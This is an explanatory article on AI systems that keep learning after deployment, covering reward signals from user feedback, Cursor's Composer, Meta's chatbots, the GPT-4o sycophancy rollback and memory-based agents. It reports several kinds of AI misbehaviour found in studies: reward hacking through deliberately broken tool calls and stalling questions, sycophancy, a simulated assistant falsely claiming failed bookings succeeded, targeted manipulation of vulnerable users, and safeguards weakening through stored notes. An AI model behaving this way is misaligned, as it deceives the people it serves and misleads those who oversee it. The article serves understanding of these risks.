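# AI systems that keep learning after deployment: how they acquire unsafe behaviour and who answers for the harm

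## What it means for a system to keep learning after release

Continual learning is change in an AI system's behaviour after release, caused by what the system encounters in use. It can happen because the system stores what it encounters or because someone retrains the system on it. Most AI systems do not change in this way. A developer trains, tests and releases the system, and users get the version that was tested.

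The ride-hailing company Lyft put such a system into service in 2021. It assigns drivers to passengers on a platform that makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. Matching programs had typically used a fixed rule, which engineers recalibrated from time to time. Lyft's program revises its own estimates of what a match is worth, using the outcomes of matches it has just made. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe it as the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn this way. The rule Lyft tested therefore differs slightly from the rule in use a month later. The same passenger on the same corner, with the same cars nearby, may get a different driver without any engineer having chosen the change. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the full launch, they ran long trials in which the live service alternated between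 competing matching rules.

A bad match wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Software that steers a car or sets the dose on an infusion pump is safety-critical. Learning after release is a much harder problem in such systems, and in general-purpose systems such as chatbots, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

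### The learning loop

A modern AI system consists largely of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit in a network affects another, and together they determine how the system responds to an input. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the responses become useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the usual process for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train the model on a huge body of text, adjust the weights further using human feedback so that it behaves acceptably, then freeze the weights and deploy the model, which means putting it to work with real users. After that, telling the chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

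A system that learns after deployment runs in a loop. It acts, for instance by showing a programmer a suggested line of code, and observes the reaction, in this case whether the programmer accepts or ignores the line. Some procedure turns the reaction into a number, called the reward signal, which training is meant to increase. An update then makes actions that received a high reward more likely, and the updated system acts again.

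In this loop, unlike in training on a fixed dataset, the system's outputs affect what it learns from next. When Lyft's program sends a driver across town, it changes where the free cars are, which affects the next set of outcomes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, point out that this can happen passively, when people react to an output and their reaction becomes the next input. It can also happen actively, when the system picks its own next input, as an AI agent does when it chooses which tool to run. Two copies released on the same day will diverge simply because they meet different users and tasks.

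### Four levels, and a notation for them

"Learning" covers mechanisms whose effects last for very different lengths of time. Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing in May 2026, sort them by the part of the system that changes. (They call the last two levels storage-based and parameter-based.)

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | A model that treats every query separately |
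| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that follows a correction from earlier in the conversation |
| Memory-based | Notes or records outside the weights | Until someone or something deletes or overwrites them | A chatbot that recalls a user's job next week |
| Weight-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Until a later update undoes it | A matching program that revises its own estimates |

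A product can combine levels. A coding assistant, for example, may have fixed weights, a file of notes on the project and a long session in progress. Its behaviour on Friday can depend on what happened on Monday, even though people often call such an assistant frozen because its weights don't change.

One notation covers all four levels. Let x be an input. Let z be the system's internal state, meaning everything it carries over from the past: earlier messages, stored notes, the weights themselves. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the output as a random draw from the distribution

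p(· | z, x)

that is, the probability of each possible output given the state z and the input x. After each exchange, an update rule computes a new state from the old state, the input x, the output y and the feedback r from the environment. With U for that rule:

z(new) = U(z, x, y, r)

In a frozen system z never leaves its starting value z₀, so the same input has the same odds of each output for every user on every day. Ordinary safety testing relies on this. Suppose testers send a system 1,000 harmful requests and it declines 990 of them, or 99 per cent. If the system is frozen, that refusal rate still applies after release, within sampling error. If it learns, the testers have measured the rate only at z₀. After 500 conversations it might still be 99 per cent, or it might be 60, and testers cannot tell which from the original result. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point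 at Davos in January 2026, as Transformer reported. Teachers of machine learning tell students that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", and Choi warned that for models that learn in use, the earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

The state is too large to inspect number by number. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose tracking how a shorter description, the behavioural profile, changes over time. The profile covers what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities).

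### Who checks a change, whom it reaches, who can read it

Lyft's program learns online, meaning that it changes while it operates and nobody reviews each change first. Offline learning produces a new version, which somebody can test before it replaces the old one. WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* describes an offline case. The startup Trajectory logs cases where a customer's AI falls short, such as when an AI support agent has to hand a shopper with a return over to a human. It trains a new model on those failures as often as every week, and the model stays static in between. WIRED concedes that critics could say this is not true continual learning, and Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases and one-off retraining from their definition. The broader definition includes it, because experience in use still causes the change. Shorter intervals between versions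 leave less time to check them. One of Trajectory's founders told WIRED that updates could eventually come every hour or with "every interaction", and the coding company Cursor already retrains its code-completion model in cycles of about two hours. People can study a new version in a week, but two hours probably leaves time for little more than automated tests.

A change can also stay with one user or reach everybody. In-context learning stays with the user in the session, while notes and weight updates can be kept for one user or shared. A shared update spreads a bad lesson to all users at once, but it leaves only one version to examine. Separate updates limit a bad lesson to one user, but they create many versions. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that the founders of Engram, a startup that wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, imagine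 a world in which everyone has a model that is always training. There would then be at least as many models as users, and no tester could examine each one after every change.

Memories and weight updates also differ in how easily people can inspect them. Memories usually consist of text, so a user or an auditor can open the file, find the sentence that says the customer prefers short answers, and delete it. A weight update is a list of numerical adjustments, possibly billions of them, and reading the list reveals almost nothing about what the system will now do. Still, this is a weaker reason to prefer memories than it may seem, because nobody can work out from a note alone how the model will apply it in a situation the note's writer never thought of.

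Developers also have practical reasons not to rely on notes alone. Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), an article on Chinese and American firms in the field, lists three drawbacks. The system has to reread its notes every time, the notes pile up and may contradict one another, and they can't give the model an ability it lacks. The article suggests keeping facts in memory, proven procedures in stored instructions and tools, and only stable, recurring changes of behaviour in the weights.

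### What is in use in December 2026

Practically every chatbot uses in-context learning, and memory is now common too. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

Weight-based learning is common in narrow products such as ride matching, code completion and the social media algorithms that adjust what people see to their interests in real time. It is also used in factory inspection. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) announced an MVTec feature for adapting image-recognition software as production conditions change.

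Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest public example of a general-purpose model that is updated frequently. According to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog, Musk confirmed in March 2026 that the model would get weekly upgrades. AIgazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI deploys a version, collects user feedback, learns from it and compares the new version with the old one before release. That would be offline learning. Both sources are weak, and neither establishes how much of each upgrade comes from users' conversations.

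*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reported in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself as people use it. This probably still holds. In July 2026 Founder Park reported that no team had yet got the whole loop, from action through experience and signal to a change in the weights, to run by itself after deployment. Two models released that month were marketed as close to this. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is meant for customers to retrain. Macaron V1, from the Chinese laboratory Mind Lab, adds four small trainable modules to a frozen model of 744 billion weights, and developers teach it something new by training another module and adding it. Going by these descriptions, both models still need people to set up the training.

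In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight language model access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems, and a way to run itself. The model found an internal pattern that separated the answers it had finished from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model then scored 6.6 points higher on 490 problems it had never seen. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks Fan and colleagues' paper could come to be seen as a major turning point. However, the model worked from graded answers, which are a much clearer signal than users' reactions.

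Labs are cautious partly because new training tends to overwrite what a network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer reports some evidence that the problem may be worse in larger language models. Labs are also cautious because, if every piece of user feedback altered the weights, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training.

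### The case for letting systems learn

Behdin and colleagues dispute that freezing a system is the cautious option, even if learning undermines the tests. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, a setting that is too complex for the system to master beforehand and in which its performance is still scored after release. They argue that the best system in such a setting never stops learning, because the world changes around a fixed system in four ways.

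A system's own actions may change its environment, as when a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content alters what its users like. Conditions may also change for outside reasons, such as seasons, markets or worn hardware. Goals change too, as when a regulator tightens a rule or a company sets new priorities. The system also meets situations that were absent from its training, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible. In the notation above, freezing the system keeps z constant but doesn't stop x from changing. The old test result is still correct for the old inputs, but the system now receives different ones.

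Behdin and colleagues illustrated this with a toy experiment in which a program had to swing a simulated hinged rod upright and hold it there while friction in the hinge grew over time, as if it were rusting. They compared a program that kept learning with frozen checkpoints (saved versions) of the same program, taken every 30,000 steps of a 250,000-step run. With a clean hinge, the two ended up performing equally well. With the rusting hinge, the frozen versions failed because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the program that kept learning held the rod up. The pattern recurred across 30 runs. There is also some evidence from real deployments. Lyft credits its program with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and shorter waits for passengers.

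Behdin and colleagues conclude from this that a fixed system either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which carries its own risks. The claim about degradation is convincing for any system that stays in service long enough, so passing its tests does not make a fixed system safe.

The argument from there to continuous learning is weaker. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and admit that a failing sensor can corrupt whatever a system learns from it. A robot vacuum cleaner in a home gets only sporadic feedback. Their examples of reliable feedback are clicks, revenue and the share of suggestions that users accept. A company can count these accurately, but they don't measure harm. The rusting hinge example avoids these problems because the simulation computes the correct score at every step.

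They also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way of learning, but they object that people, rather than the system, then decide when and how it changes. In a safety-critical setting, that human control is much of retraining's appeal. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to monitor a learning system constantly and to keep a fallback ready in case it behaves unexpectedly, but a fallback is used only after something has started to go wrong. Lyft could accept some poor matches while its program learned, but an infusion pump has no such margin for error. For a device like that, changing conditions are a reason to retrain often and check each version before it reaches a patient.

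## How user feedback can reward the wrong behaviour

Behdin and colleagues' case for continual learning depends on a reward signal that developers can trust. For chatbots and coding assistants, much of that signal comes from users. Their reactions are plentiful, cost the developer almost nothing and come from the people the product is for. But a reaction shows what somebody liked or put up with at that moment. This differs slightly from what the developer wants to know, and training can greatly amplify the difference.

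### From a reaction to a reward

Some user feedback is deliberate, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a written complaint. Other feedback is a by-product of use, such as whether a chatbot user sends another message within ten minutes or comes back the next day, or whether a programmer keeps an edit, deletes it or sends an irritated follow-up.

In the simplest case, each kind of reaction earns a fixed number. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward for Tab, Cursor's code-completion model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

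0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing only when p is above 25 per cent. After training on a more elaborate version of this reward, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Cursor wanted exactly this, because suggestions with little chance of acceptance mostly distract people.

Users rarely react to chatbot replies. On Meta's assistant, they put a heart on about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. It learned from a million past replies and could then score replies no user had seen. During training, the chatbot drafted four replies to each prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest.

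The heart is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the benefit to the user, and the reward model's prediction is a proxy for the heart. Han and colleagues checked whether hearts were linked to continued use. Users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still using the assistant in their second week. But continued use is also only a proxy for benefit, since people also return to things that do them no good.

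The errors in these proxies are systematic, so more data does not average them out. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors in the training of Meta's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave their thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the useful clarifying question before it, so a model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs also clustered at the end of conversations, when users were saying thank you or good night, which taught the reward model to score flattery highly. Han and colleagues' reward model gave justified refusals low scores, because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. It was also poor at telling true replies from false ones. These errors came mostly from sincere users, but *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of deliberately false ratings is enough to make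 a model spread incorrect information.

### When approval outweighs quality

Developers usually combine several scores into one reward, and the weights decide which behaviour wins. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval. A flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval carries a share w of the weight and quality carries the rest, the totals are

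honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two answers score equally at w = 0.5. At w = 0.4 the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66, and at w = 0.6 the flattering one does, 0.74 to 0.68. A developer who raises the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 may expect a slightly warmer tone, but the change reverses which answer training favours. Training a homework assistant on a student's reactions would create the same problem, since a finished answer may please the student more than a hint.

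Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Stronger training can make sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the strength of training with a number N, where a larger N favours the highest-scoring replies more heavily. If the reward model, which scores the replies, slightly overrates agreement, then agreement will be overrepresented in those replies.

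Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users of the live product.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
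| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to send a heart as a conversation closes, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one. As a result, the version that gave hearts the most weight began ending conversations for no reason, and it said goodbye again and again when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their safety scores fell too.

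The 28 per cent rise was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128, and it came with a 16 per cent fall in the helpfulness score of Meta's model. This happened with hearts carrying less than a quarter of the total weight, well below the halfway point in the worked example. The two weights are not strictly comparable, because Meta applied each score to a separate set of prompts.

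### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a faster loop for Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for the user. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens (fragments of text).
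2. Cursor's data pipeline turns those responses into reward signals.
3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through automated tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the version and starts collecting reactions to it.

Short training cycles leave little time for checking, but they also improve the training. Reactions to a model are most useful for training that same version, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Nie and colleagues measured a similar effect at Meta, where training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, instead of earlier ones, raised their measure of how heavily people used the chatbots by 10.6 per cent.

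Cursor ran A/B tests, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The trained version of Composer 1.5 made modest gains. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. A kept edit is better evidence of quality than a heart reaction, because programmers usually delete code that doesn't work, but they also keep code whose faults they haven't noticed.

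Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first was to make invalid tool calls, the commands it uses to read a file or run a program, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these attempts didn't lower its score.

Some made-up values show why. Let success earn +1, failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. With a chance p of success, a real attempt earns on average

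p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is below zero whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, trying earns −0.4 and a broken call earns 0. This doesn't require the model to plan anything. Each failure makes a real attempt at similar tasks slightly less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the alternatives become more likely. The broken call is an alternative that never gets a bad score.

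The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call now earns −1, so even an attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success scores better, averaging −0.9. Before the fix, the arithmetic was the same as for Tab, where Cursor wanted the model to hold back when its chances were poor. But an agent asked to fix a bug should try, or admit that it can't.

The second evasion was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so code it never wrote could not lower its reward. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This is often the right response to an ambiguous request, so no single conversation would have looked wrong. The fault appeared only in the overall rate of editing, which would have fallen steeply if Cursor's engineers had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. An agent that learns from stored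 notes can pick up similar shortcuts without any change to its weights.

### Whether real users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's reaction and the final reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while cheating in the live product affects people who are trying to get work done, and their dissatisfaction turns each hack into what the post calls "a bug report".

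There is some support for training on real use instead of a simulation or a reward model's predictions. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and use tricks in the simulation that they don't use in production. Live training removes that gap. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training a video recommender on viewers' actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.610 per cent, while training it on a reward model's predictions raised it by 0.537 per cent. The difference is small, and longer viewing isn't necessarily good for the viewer.

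The best evidence comes from Meta's character chatbots. Nie and colleagues released eight versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them increased engagement. The exception was version 12. Before its live test, a reward model trained on users' conversations had preferred its replies to its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for the successful versions. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well without engaging users more, partly, it seems, by using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a score above 65 per cent as a warning. They also do not train directly on users' reactions, but use them only to help rank candidate replies.

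Cursor's two cases support the argument less well. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but the pipeline discarded those examples, so the dissatisfaction never affected the reward. Engineers watching a chart found the problem with the clarifying questions. In both cases, users' reactions became useful only after someone had examined the right data.

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the feedback can catch code that crashes but not a security hole that surfaces months later. Relying on users' bug reports also exposes them to the bugs. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's training infrastructure, points out in the same interview that a failed attempt in simulation wastes some computing time, while one in production gives a customer a bad experience.

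Jackson and colleagues write that live training works "if our reward truly captures what users want". Programmers want code that runs, and can usually find out whether it does. But someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance may be delighted with a bad answer, and so have no reason to report it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its training combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model handled memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked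 example, this corresponds to giving approval more weight relative to quality.

OpenAI's offline tests, run before any user saw the model, generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one candidate, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. It draws on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

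The people who tried the model by hand were less happy with it. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. The newspaper describes a clearer warning, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, according to three employees. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the numbers than to these concerns. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

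The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

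The A/B test failed because it was not independent of the training. It measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings, so a more flattering model would be expected to do well. The offline tests did not rely on users' approval, but they were too narrow to catch sycophancy. Only the people testing the model by hand sensed that something was wrong, and OpenAI overruled them. The company has since said that behavioural problems can block a release even when the A/B results look good.

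This is also relevant to Cursor's argument. Real users exposed the fault within a weekend by complaining in public, but the users in the A/B test, whose reactions the company was counting, had liked the model.

The thumbs signal's contribution is less certain. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These accounts suggest that user feedback contributed, but none separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

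The rollback did not remove the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. In August the company replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less, but the commercial pressure to give approval more weight remained. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

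### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on user approval could produce behaviour worse than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and each round of training used the latest ratings.

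The experiment had four settings, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks. As a booking assistant, it had a tool that always failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

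In the first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement. When Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users to 2 per cent, the model still learned to give them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. A model earns the most reward by treating the two groups differently, because encouraging everyone would lose the majority's approval and encouraging nobody would lose the minority's. Users' descriptions of themselves contained enough clues for the model to tell the groups apart. The result held even when those descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

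Such a model is hard to detect from average test scores. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the version trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on these tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

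The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that would happen in a real product. It involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting in which the model advised hesitant users was unrealistic. Their largest model had 27 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. The results may therefore understate the danger, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

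Han and colleagues later tested parts of the argument on real people at Meta by training a model on users' approval. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be emotionally involved. The side effects they found were cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, which are much milder than anything in the simulation. The reward also included helpfulness and safety, which probably helped keep the side effects mild. However, they looked for changes by reading examples and measuring how positive the tone was, which could easily miss harm directed at one user in fifty.

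Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined whether real users approve of replies that may harm them. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but a rating given at the time cannot reflect later regret.

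Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic's methods are meant to make safer by training it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so replacing raw ratings with a reward model's scores does not reliably prevent the wrong behaviour from being rewarded.

Together these findings support the 2024 simulation's assumption that some real users reward replies that are bad for them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a much smaller share than the simulation's 2 per cent, although Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the share fell. Neither later study tested whether a chatbot learns to target susceptible people. Testing this would mean training a chatbot on real users' approval and then comparing how it treats susceptible people with how it treats everyone else, and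 the training could harm the susceptible people.

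## How ordinary use can weaken a system's safeguards

A system can become less safe even when its users intend no harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical chatbot that refuses requests and meets pushback from users. Most of these users have a legitimate purpose, and many are annoyed developers. If the chatbot learns from users' satisfaction, it learns that giving in usually satisfies them, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often.

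Suppose that out of 1,000 users who push back when a system refuses a request, 980 have good reasons and 20 want help with something dangerous. If the system gives in, all 1,000 get what they wanted, so their feedback contains no sign that anything went wrong.

Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether harmless experience weakens safeguards. Most studied agents that keep notes while their weights stay fixed.

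### How an agent reuses its experience

After finishing a task, an agent with memory-based learning condenses what it did, and how well it went, into a short note. It adds the note to a store, M. When a new task x arrives, a search picks out the notes that look most relevant, M(x), and pastes them into the prompt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's output as

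y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the unchanged model and the square brackets join the task and the notes into one text. The notes affect the output in the same way as anything else in the prompt.

The notes can contain nothing unsafe. In a simulated household, one agent had stored the advice to find a desk lamp before trying to turn it on, and a note that unnecessary steps do no harm as long as the main task gets done. Both notes were in its prompt when it was told to pour water over an alarm clock and switch the clock on.

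### Harmless tasks, then harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues gave agents only harmless tasks to learn from and then tested them on harmful ones. The web agents practised on 812 tasks in simulated online shops, forums and similar sites. They were tested on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks such as fraudulent clicking, and on 657 web cases from the larger Agent-SafetyBench. The household agents practised on 269 harmless chores and were tested on 269 hazardous ones from SafeAgentBench. GPT-4o rated the results, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human annotators.

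The table shows the percentage of harmful test tasks that an agent carried out (the attack success rate) before and after it had notes to draw on.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
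| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Safety worsened in all 21 comparisons. Some of the changes are small. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise on BrowserART was six tasks out of 100, which could be chance on its own, but chance is a poor explanation for the whole table. Claude started out much safer than GPT-4o on BrowserART, but its rate rose by about the same proportion, 35 per cent.

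The agents in these tests drew on a fixed set of notes, but Zhao and colleagues also tested agents that kept adding notes as they worked. The attack success rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, which had more than 800 tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose gradually from about 52 to over 55 per cent.

Prompt length is unlikely to explain the rise in harmful behaviour, although notes make the prompt longer and long prompts can degrade a model's performance. Zhao and colleagues tested this on five models by removing the notes and padding the standing instructions to the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the harmful tasks originally, 38 per cent with padding and 51 per cent with notes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17, 17 and 22 per cent. The padding was not quite neutral,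 because it elaborated on instructions that included safety requirements. In the household test, it lowered Claude's rate from the original 30.1 per cent to 26.8 per cent. Irrelevant notes of the same length would have been a cleaner comparison.

Part of the measured decline in safety came from the agents becoming more competent. An agent that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe, so anything that helps it finish tasks will raise its attack success rate. Three annotators examined the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In at most 17 per cent of the BrowserART cases, but 39 per cent of Claude's household cases, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so that a harmful attempt that used to fail now worked.

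In most of the other cases, the notes contained a procedure, either a general one such as "open, then place" or one that is dangerous in the wrong setting, such as lighting something. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent learns from the notes to act and never to refrain. Harmless tasks rarely call for a refusal, so the notes contain no examples of one. Giving the agent more notes per task made it less safe, even though each note was harmless.

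The researchers also tested whether storing refusals would keep the agents safe. They added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled which responses went into memory. Notes from harmful tasks that the agents had carried out made them steadily less safe. Notes about refusals, alone or mixed with the others, largely stopped the rise in attack success, but the agents also began to refuse harmless tasks and so completed fewer of them.

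### Misevolution

A self-improving agent can change its memory, weights, tools and workflows. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for such an agent's unintended drift into harmful behaviour, and they looked for it in all four.

The largest drop in refusals came from memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. Without those strategies in memory, it refused 99.4 per cent of 160 requests to write malicious software. With them, it refused 54.4 per cent. Successful attacks rose from one (0.6 per cent) to 33 (20.6 per cent). In another 40 cases, the agent neither refused nor produced what the test counted as a successful attack. Added competence can't explain the drop in refusals, because the test counted refusals directly.

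Memory can also reproduce the problem of flawed rewards without any training. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one, reassuring replies had earned a medical assistant high ratings, and it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the highly rated but wrong action in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. None of the models did so without the history. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judged the answers.

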